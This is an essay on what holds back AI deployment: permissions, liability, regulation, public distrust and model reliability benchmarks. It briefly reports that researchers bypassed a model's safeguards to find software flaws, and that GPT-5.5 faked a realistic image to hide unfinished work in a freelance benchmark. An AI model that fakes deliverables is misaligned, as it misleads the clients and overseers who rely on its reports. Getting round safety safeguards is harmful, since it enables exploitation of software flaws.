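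An agent that uses someone else's website or software may need the owner's permission as well as the user's. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. Earlier that year, Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk for their AI tools. Amazon and Salesforce both sell AI assistants of their own, so they have commercial as well as security reasons to keep rivals out.

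South warns that websites trying to block harmful bots may also shut out well-behaved agents. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let an agent attach a cryptographic signature to each request to prove who operates it. This would help websites admit agents they trust, but it would also make agents easier to refuse.

### Who pays for a mistake

If the agent sends the $4,200 to a fraudster, the insurer will probably bear the loss, at least at first. Current law generally treats an agent as a tool of the company that uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a passenger about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument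 and ordered the airline to pay.

The insurer could try to recover the money from its bank or its AI supplier. But American rules on business transfers usually protect a bank that followed a reasonable security procedure its customer had agreed to, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability by contract. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so a company can't be sure how a court would divide a large loss.

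Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering policies for AI failures in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London.

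These changes probably affect contract terms more often than they stop a deployment. A general liability policy covers harm to other people, so it would not have paid for the insurer's own stray payment anyway. A company that pays 125,000 invoices a year can treat an occasional loss of $4,200 as a running cost. Insurance matters more for rare, very large losses, and for small firms. A start-up selling an agent to hospitals may lose the sale if it can't show it is insured.

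Direct evidence is thin. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) surveyed 14 people at banks and consultancies about using AI to analyse cyber threats. Eight reported infrequent use because they could not interpret its results or get enough assurance about them. That suggests some financial firms hold back when they can't justify a system's output to an auditor, but the sample is tiny and the finding isn't about insurance. The insurance companies whose agents decide claims under adjusters' logins deployed them even though their records would make blame very hard to assign.

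### How quickly permissions loosen

Those who disagree think permission mostly follows reliability. If so, companies restrict agents because the agents make mistakes, and will relax the rules once the agents make fewer of them or the gain is large enough.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It covers 86 agent systems that organisations were using or piloting between April and November 2025. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams named reliability as their biggest challenge, and they gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable. Many of those interviewed released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there did less damage. The models are now more than a year old, and the respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so the 68% figure may not describe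 agents today. But the teams' reasons suggest that they restricted their agents because the agents were unreliable.

Usage records show that people give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still watching. By August 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw, but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

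Anthropic then removed most of the approval requests. On August 14, it made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans, and it later announced the same change for most of its other apps. Large organisations had to opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review it. In the companies that adopted the check, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes than people who didn't. If the check caused the difference, approval requests had been limiting deployment, though not drastically. But the most enthusiastic programmers may have adopted it first, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

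Anthropic's interpretation of the records from early 2026 is closer to the view that agents lack permission. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models appeared, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more independence than users gave them. That is plausible, although the product was also improving and users were attempting bigger tasks. When the agent stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12% of the time and for approval 11% of the time. More often (35% of the time), it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which has more to do with what the user wants than with what the agent is allowed to do.

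Programming is also an unusually easy place to loosen permissions, because programmers can usually restore deleted code from a saved copy. It accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic recorded among business customers and outside developers, and only 0.8% of all those actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An insurer may never recover a payment sent to a fraudster, so how quickly programmers stopped approving commands is weak evidence of how soon a finance director will stop approving payments. Even a more reliable shopping agent would still need Amazon's permission to use its site.

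## The case that law and public distrust hold AI back

People who think law and public distrust are the main limit on AI believe it would already do much more medical, legal and transport work if regulators and the public let it. Companies can't give themselves every permission they need. A hospital that fully trusts its AI still can't let it sign a mammogram report if the law reserves that job for a doctor, and nobody can use a model that the government has ordered off the market.

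People who argue that law and public distrust hold AI back point to three obstacles. Sector rules govern what AI may do in a particular trade. Governments have also begun to control which models developers may release, which affects every trade at once. And people may refuse AI even where the law allows it.

### Medical imaging

In the United States, a developer needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI that looks for disease in scans. Most developers apply for 510(k) clearance, which means showing that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. By July 2025, 96% of authorised AI devices had taken this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. In the second quarter of 2026, an ordinary clearance took a median of 170.5 days, and two products with no precedent took 328 and 485 days, according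 to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

The law therefore delays an ordinary product by about half a year, but it hasn't kept many products off the market. The FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Hospitals can choose from more than 1,200 imaging products, although some are new versions of old ones.

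Some developers still see the review as a barrier. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt several kinds of radiology software under certain conditions. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, the company called the existing policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". The FDA refused in April 2026. Its reasons included uneven performance, the risk of false results and the difficulty of monitoring products after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

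If clearance were the main obstacle, hospitals should be using cleared products heavily, and some are. Antonopoulos describes a network of 20 imaging centres where 91% of radiologists had used AI and results came back 16% faster for knee scans and 33% faster for injury X-rays. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments use AI, but it has not reduced radiologists' overall workload, according to *More work than relief*, AuntMinnieEurope's report on a 2025 census.

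Other radiologists and many imaging managers are unconvinced, for reasons that faster clearance would not address. About 47% of 215 American breast-imaging specialists said they had adopted AI for detecting cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. In an older survey reported by Health Imaging, 80% of radiologists who didn't use AI saw no benefit in it, and nearly a third could not justify the cost or had no say in buying it. Black Book, a market-research firm, found in November 2025 that three in four imaging managers saw no clear financial return.

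AI adoption varies even among uses that need no medical approval. Only 13% of British radiology departments use AI to schedule staff, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. American doctors have been keener on AI for paperwork, much of which also falls outside FDA review. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that 81% of them used AI of some kind in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, and that they increasingly used it for clinical notes. Light regulation may have helped there, but it wasn't enough to make AI scheduling common in British radiology.

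Payment rules can also hold back medical AI. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, generally pays for the scan and a doctor's interpretation, with nothing extra for the AI, so the hospital has to recover the cost of the software by saving time or attracting patients. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) searched 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for billing codes created for AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims.

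Legal permission alone did little to spread the eye-disease tools. In 2018 the FDA authorised one that gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image, and insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021. Yet use was still low for a country with more than 30 million diabetics. A clinic has to buy a special camera, train someone to use it and see enough diabetic patients to cover the cost.

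For most imaging AI, though, a doctor must still read the scan and sign the report, and that requirement probably holds AI back more than clearance does. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to pick out the low-risk images and gave those to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. In the US, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and federal law requires a qualified doctor to do it, so AI has no second reader to replace. Dropping that requirement could save far more time than faster clearance would, but only if AI could safely read mammograms alone, which the Swedish trial didn't test.

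### Driverless cars

Most imaging AI helps a doctor with part of a job, whereas a driverless taxi replaces the driver. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so a driverless car with ordinary controls needs no federal approval in advance. The states decide whether it may drive on their roads.

California has some of the strictest rules for driverless cars. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to the Department of Motor Vehicles for a deployment permit. It also needs $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and a second agency must approve it before it can charge passengers. In 2025 only Waymo, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz held the deployment permit. Waymo's taxis have no supervisor on board, but remote staff advise the car in ambiguous situations. Passengers pay the fare, so Waymo faces no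 equivalent of Medicare's payment rules, though it has to pay for the cars and the remote staff.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, gave more than 14 million rides in 2025. Uber arranged roughly a thousand times as many trips that year, although its total is worldwide and includes deliveries.

Differences between states give a rough idea of how much the law matters. The law clearly limited Waymo in New York in 2025. The state required a human driver, so Waymo could only test there with someone at the wheel, while it carried passengers in Phoenix without one. Texas, by contrast, had allowed driverless cars without a special permit since 2017 and stopped its cities from banning them. Yet Waymo didn't open to the public in Austin until 2025, two years after it began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco under California's stricter rules. The technology, the supply of cars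 and the choice of market seem to have mattered more than the permit.

Poor performance can also lead to a legal ban. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying in part that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. The crash, as well as the law, held Cruise back. Waymo kept its permits. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team largely from Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles.

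### Whether rules slow adoption or encourage it

A hospital can't easily test 20 products on thousands of its own patients, so official approval at least shows that a product has met a minimum standard. RSNA, a radiologists' society, said that developers had trained most imaging models only on past records and that few had run trials that followed new patients. It added that the exemption Harrison.ai petitioned for would have let entirely new products into hospitals without review.

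Economists have measured both effects for other medical devices. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found that after the FDA moved some types of device into a lighter category of regulation, more companies entered the market, more new products appeared, and deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably rise. Grennan and Town (2020) compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Europe required less testing and got new stents sooner, but they estimated that the stricter American rules were close to the best balance, because testing told doctors which stents worked well. The two findings are compatible, since the FDA presumably relaxed its rules for devices it already understood, but much imaging AI is newer and less well understood than those devices.

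The evidence on AI itself is weaker. Lee and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand American managers and showed some of them information about possible AI regulation. Those managers said they would adopt less AI, but they may have overreacted to what they had just read, and the study measured only intentions.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when companies or public bodies use it in areas such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or when it is part of certain regulated products. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

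| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

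Under the new dates, the high-risk duties can't have forced a European bank to limit its use of AI in 2026, although some banks may have held back in anticipation. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives one reason for the delay, which is that companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. Without those, a developer would have had to guess what the law required, and its customers would have got little assurance from its attempt to comply.

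### Government control over new models

In 2026 the United States government began to intervene in the release of general-purpose models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", a label that the director of the National Security Agency gives to models with sufficiently advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using the scheme to create compulsory licensing, which Just Security argued would have needed statutory authority.

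Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force a developer to withdraw two models. The government had previously applied these controls to AI mainly by restricting chip sales.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. Selected security partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
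| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the general release of GPT-5.6 |

The Commerce Department imposed the ban after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could do the same. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The ban covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time.

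Critics with quite different politics concluded that the voluntary scheme was really a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said so in June, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later agreed. The administration reportedly completed the scheme in early August but kept it secret and had still not published it by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so developers had no public rules to follow.

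The direct effect on deployment was small. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, and it returned less than three weeks later. GPT-5.6 went from limited to general release in 13 days. In the meantime, customers could use older models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Without the intervention, they would have had a better model a few weeks earlier, but there is little reason to think many more people would have used AI. OpenAI nevertheless objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to this kind of review becoming the norm, saying that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

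Two other effects could last longer. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work. Customers have also learned that they can suddenly lose access to a model. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A cautious firm may now keep a second supplier ready, or hesitate to build an important process around the newest model.

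Even a full 30-day review of every new model would add little to the years an insurer might need to rebuild its claims process. It would matter more to programmers and security teams, who can switch to a new model the day it appears. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

### Why people use AI they don't trust

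More than a billion people use AI, yet surveys find much distrust of it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% (66 − 46) used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

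One explanation is that Pew asked about AI in daily life in general, and someone may fear for other people's jobs but still find a chatbot handy for rewriting a letter. Using AI for a letter also takes little trust, because the writer can read the result before sending it. But about two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work in the Melbourne survey admitted relying on its output without evaluating its accuracy, so convenience seems to outweigh distrust for them.

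A new service can also grow for a long time when only a minority of people trust it. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one. That is about 30 million people, and Waymo had around 2,500 cars late that year. Distrust wouldn't limit the total number of rides until Waymo had many more cars, although it could already limit rides in a particular city.

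Distrust has more effect where a few people decide for everyone else. A hospital's radiologists can reject a product that its managers want to buy, and a judge can refuse to accept a machine-written filing. Voters can press for stricter rules or, as in many American towns, oppose data centres. A patient who never learns that AI helped to read a scan has no chance to refuse it, but can still vote for a politician who promises to restrict AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, and the Cruise crash shows how quickly that can happen when a regulator can suspend a permit.

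## The case that AI is not yet reliable enough

California had good reason to stop trusting Cruise's cars, and people who think reliability is the main limit on AI believe slow adoption in general is also justified. They argue that customers have tried the product, found that it can't do most of the work they need, and sensibly kept their staff. If they are right, reorganising firms or loosening permissions would achieve little until the models improve.

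Reliability is how consistently a system gets a task right. The argument also covers work AI can't do, since a manager has to keep an employee whether AI does the work unreliably or not at all.

### The comparison with hiring

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known version of this argument. In June 2025 he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models, not because managers were stodgy. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called blaming slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

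Patel compares adopting AI with hiring. Companies hire all the time, although they can't be sure who is good and a bad choice is expensive. An AI as able as a good employee could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. Once one copy had proved itself, the company could run a thousand more without risking a bad hire. Firms should therefore adopt such an AI faster than they hire people. Since they haven't done so with today's models, Patel concludes that these models are much less capable than employees.

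Patel also argues that if models could do what staff do, companies would already be spending trillions of dollars on them. By his figure, companies pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year, or one five-thousandth of that.

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive disagreed that AI was spreading slowly. He called its diffusion "extremely fast, but not instant", since Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Any developer can easily set up Claude Code, yet start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does, because the large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million,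 and someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers.

Amodei and Patel disagree less than this suggests. Amodei said that AI had not reached the level of a good human expert at everything, and that everyone in Washington would know if it had. He expected it to get there within a few years and thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. He gave this uncertainty as a reason for not buying more compute. Patel could accept a delay of a year or two, but he objects to the claim that the abilities already exist and only diffusion is missing.

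His comparison is good evidence that current models can't replace whole employees, but much weaker evidence about whether firms use the abilities that models already have. An insurer might be right that AI can't do an adjuster's job and still be needlessly slow to let it match invoices to estimates.

The comparison between AI and skilled immigrants also leaves out permission. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says a sufficiently capable AI could join an economy immediately, as skilled immigrants do. But immigrants often need a visa, and a foreign doctor may have to requalify before treating anyone. Once they are hired, the employer's login system is set up for human users, and existing law provides ways to hold them responsible. An AI with the same skills would have neither advantage, and in the United States it still couldn't sign a mammogram report.

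The technology analyst Benedict Evans has another objection to the idea of a capability overhang. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that ChatGPT has not changed the lives of people who open it once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. He thought OpenAI talked of a "capability gap" to avoid admitting that it lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that plainly meets a need. In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, heise online similarly complained that the company would not acknowledge that AI may not be ready for every use.

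Evans is right that low use doesn't prove that users are at fault. But his criticism is about consumers and chatbots, and isn't quite about reliability. Someone with nothing to ask ChatGPT on a given day wouldn't use it more if it made fewer mistakes. They might make more use of a product that took over some of their chores, but that would depend on whether it could do them unsupervised.

### Learning on the job

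Patel thinks the ability models most lack is learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's internal numbers before they release it. The model can then use any information in the request it is working on, but the work doesn't change the model. For the model to use a correction again next week, someone has to write it down and supply it again.

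Patel employs video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He has tried giving language models small jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rates their work at perhaps seven out of ten, but he cannot coach them as he would a new editor, so he still pays people to do it.

Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist's job includes many other small judgements that change from day to day. Building a separate training programme for each would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can learn from a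 few corrections.

Patel also notes that AI developers pay for their models to practise using web browsers and building Excel spreadsheets in simulations. He argues that this would be pointless if the models were about to learn these skills on the job. Amodei replied that Anthropic isn't trying to teach its models every skill. He expects practice on a wide range of tasks to produce general ability, as happened when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from across the web after training GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction.

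Amodei also thinks models can do without much of this learning. A request can hold a million tokens, which might take a person days or weeks to read, and models adapt well to that material. He rarely hears programmers complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because existing code is a written record of what earlier programmers learned. An insurance adjuster's knowledge of which repair firms pad their bills may not be written down. People who blame slow organisations also expect unwritten knowledge to delay AI, so programming's lead doesn't favour either view. Supplying months of experience with every request would also be expensive, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that making requests 16 times as long cuts a chip's output by a factor of 40.

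Models have improved a lot since that conversation, but they still fall short of good employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather the background information and use the necessary software. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

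AI models still seem to be weak at judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

None of these results directly measures learning on the job. That would require giving a model and a new employee the same work for six months, with the same corrections, and comparing them at the end. Patel expected developers to release something called continual learning during 2026, but thought that matching people might take another five to ten years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also regards continual learning as a major gap, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Amodei guessed that within one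 to three years AI would equal an editor with six months' experience.

### How small errors add up

An agent with a small chance of error at each step can have a large chance of failing a long task. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, and one uncorrected error at any step ruins the result, then the chance of completing n steps is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

At 99% per step, 50 steps succeed 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time. At 99.9%, they succeed 95% of the time.

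| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Suppose each of the insurer's 500 daily payments takes an agent 50 steps. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, nearly 200 payments a day would go wrong. At 99.9%, about 25 would. To make only the ten errors a day assumed earlier, the agent would need to get 99.96% of steps right. A difference of 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps could therefore decide whether the agent is usable.

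The formula is often too pessimistic because it leaves out recovery. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again. If the agent makes an error at a fraction e of its steps, and notices and repairs a fraction r of those errors, the rate of errors that survive is

e × (1 − r).

If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong and nine in ten of those errors are repaired, one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the agent completes 50 steps correctly 95% of the time. Repairing errors this way helps a programmer more than the insurer, because many software faults become apparent on their own, while a payment to a fraudster looks like any other payment.

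The formula also assumes that each step fails independently. Suppose instead that the agent misunderstands 1% of policies, gets all 50 steps wrong on those, and makes no other mistakes. Its average success per step is still 99%, but it now completes 99% of the tasks. Clustered errors ruin fewer tasks at the same average error rate, but they are harder to catch by repeating the work. If two agents each err independently on 1% of claims, both will be wrong on one claim in 10,000. If the second is a copy of the first and misunderstands the same policies, checking with it catches none of these errors.

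### What the tests imply for unsupervised work

Whether a firm should leave an agent's work unchecked depends on what a mistake costs. Skipping the check makes sense when

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake < cost of a check.

If checking an agent's work costs $3 and a missed mistake costs $300, skipping the check saves money only if the agent is right more than 99% of the time. If a missed mistake costs $6, the agent needs to be right more than half the time. Three current tests give some idea of how reliable models are, though each measures something different.

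#### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, video, product design and data analysis. They took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200 (mean $633). An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and it succeeds if human judges decide that its work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

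The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise to 15.8% came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project, and had a second agent criticise the first agent's work until the second agent accepted it or the budget ran out.

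At a success rate of 41.3%, more than half the projects fall short, so a client still has to inspect everything. This inspection is hard to automate. Researchers calibrated an AI judge on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom. The 3D model was crude and unfinished, but only someone who opened it would have seen that.

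An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using if a person checks its work. Suppose a client tries Fable 5.2 first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. On a $633 project, a 41.3% chance of success is worth $261. If the agent used the full $150 budget allowed for Fable 5, $111 would be left to pay someone to check its work. On a $200 project, the same chance is worth $83, which is less than the agent's budget. So the index supports supervised use on expensive projects well before it supports unsupervised use on any project. The index also leaves out projects that require dealing with other people, which people in many jobs do all day.

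#### The length of software tasks

METR measures how difficult a task AI can complete by timing people on the same task. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. The model itself usually works for less time, since agents tend to be several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the standard set has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

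The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) had estimated in March that uncertainty about task lengths might be inflating the leading models' horizons, perhaps enough to justify cutting them by about 30%.

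A firm that wants AI to work unsupervised needs it to succeed far more than half the time. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, which would require many more short tasks and would be very sensitive to any faulty ones. The formula for long tasks gives a rough estimate. If the chance of failure were the same for every minute of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of nearly nine hours at 80% and only about 23 minutes at 99%. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach eight hours about 16 months later, in the spring of 2028.

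That estimate assumes that failures are spread evenly across tasks, and they aren't. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could identify the first group in advance might let the agent do those tasks unsupervised right away. That would require repeatedly testing the agent on the firm's own work, and new tasks would have to resemble the ones tested.

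METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work. METR compares them to work that a new hire or freelancer could do with little knowledge of the project, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the results as a whole. Task length may not be the right measure for other kinds of work. In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models could produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music.

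#### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can get easy questions right every time. The questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, come in 136 groups of four close variants. A model attempts every question six times. From the results, the researchers calculate how often it would give 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant in a group.

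The table compares these results with what the formula for long tasks would predict if every error were independent.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

All four models do much better than the formula predicts, because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. A firm can find the first kind of failure by testing, and repeating a question and taking the most common answer may help with the second.

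Using a rival company's model to check an answer may help less than expected. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although most had little trouble with the other three. Wrong answers also usually come without any sign of doubt. The share that expressed doubt or offered an alternative was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, so a firm that had people review only those answers would miss most of the mistakes.

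These percentages don't show how often AI fails in an ordinary office, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and they tested the models without tools. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The insurer should therefore worry more about an agent that assesses photographs of water damage than about one that reads typed invoices.

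Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' scores on a single try. But people and models were weak in different areas. The volunteers were worst at logic and arithmetic, where models did best, and were better at reading images. Offices have had a long time to build checks for human mistakes, and those checks may not suit a model that is excellent at arithmetic but miscounts the keys on a ring.

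### Whether use follows reliability

If reliability were the only limit, use should jump when models improve, but total use shows no obvious jumps. Anthropic's records for early 2026 showed people letting its coding agent work alone for steadily longer, with no sudden change when a new model appeared.

But growth would also be smooth if each kind of work had its own threshold, because thousands of small jumps would happen at different times. An improved model might make AI usable for one firm's tax returns and another's product photographs, while changing nothing for someone who already had a good enough tool. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new model no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A fairer test would follow one kind of work from the date models became able to do it.

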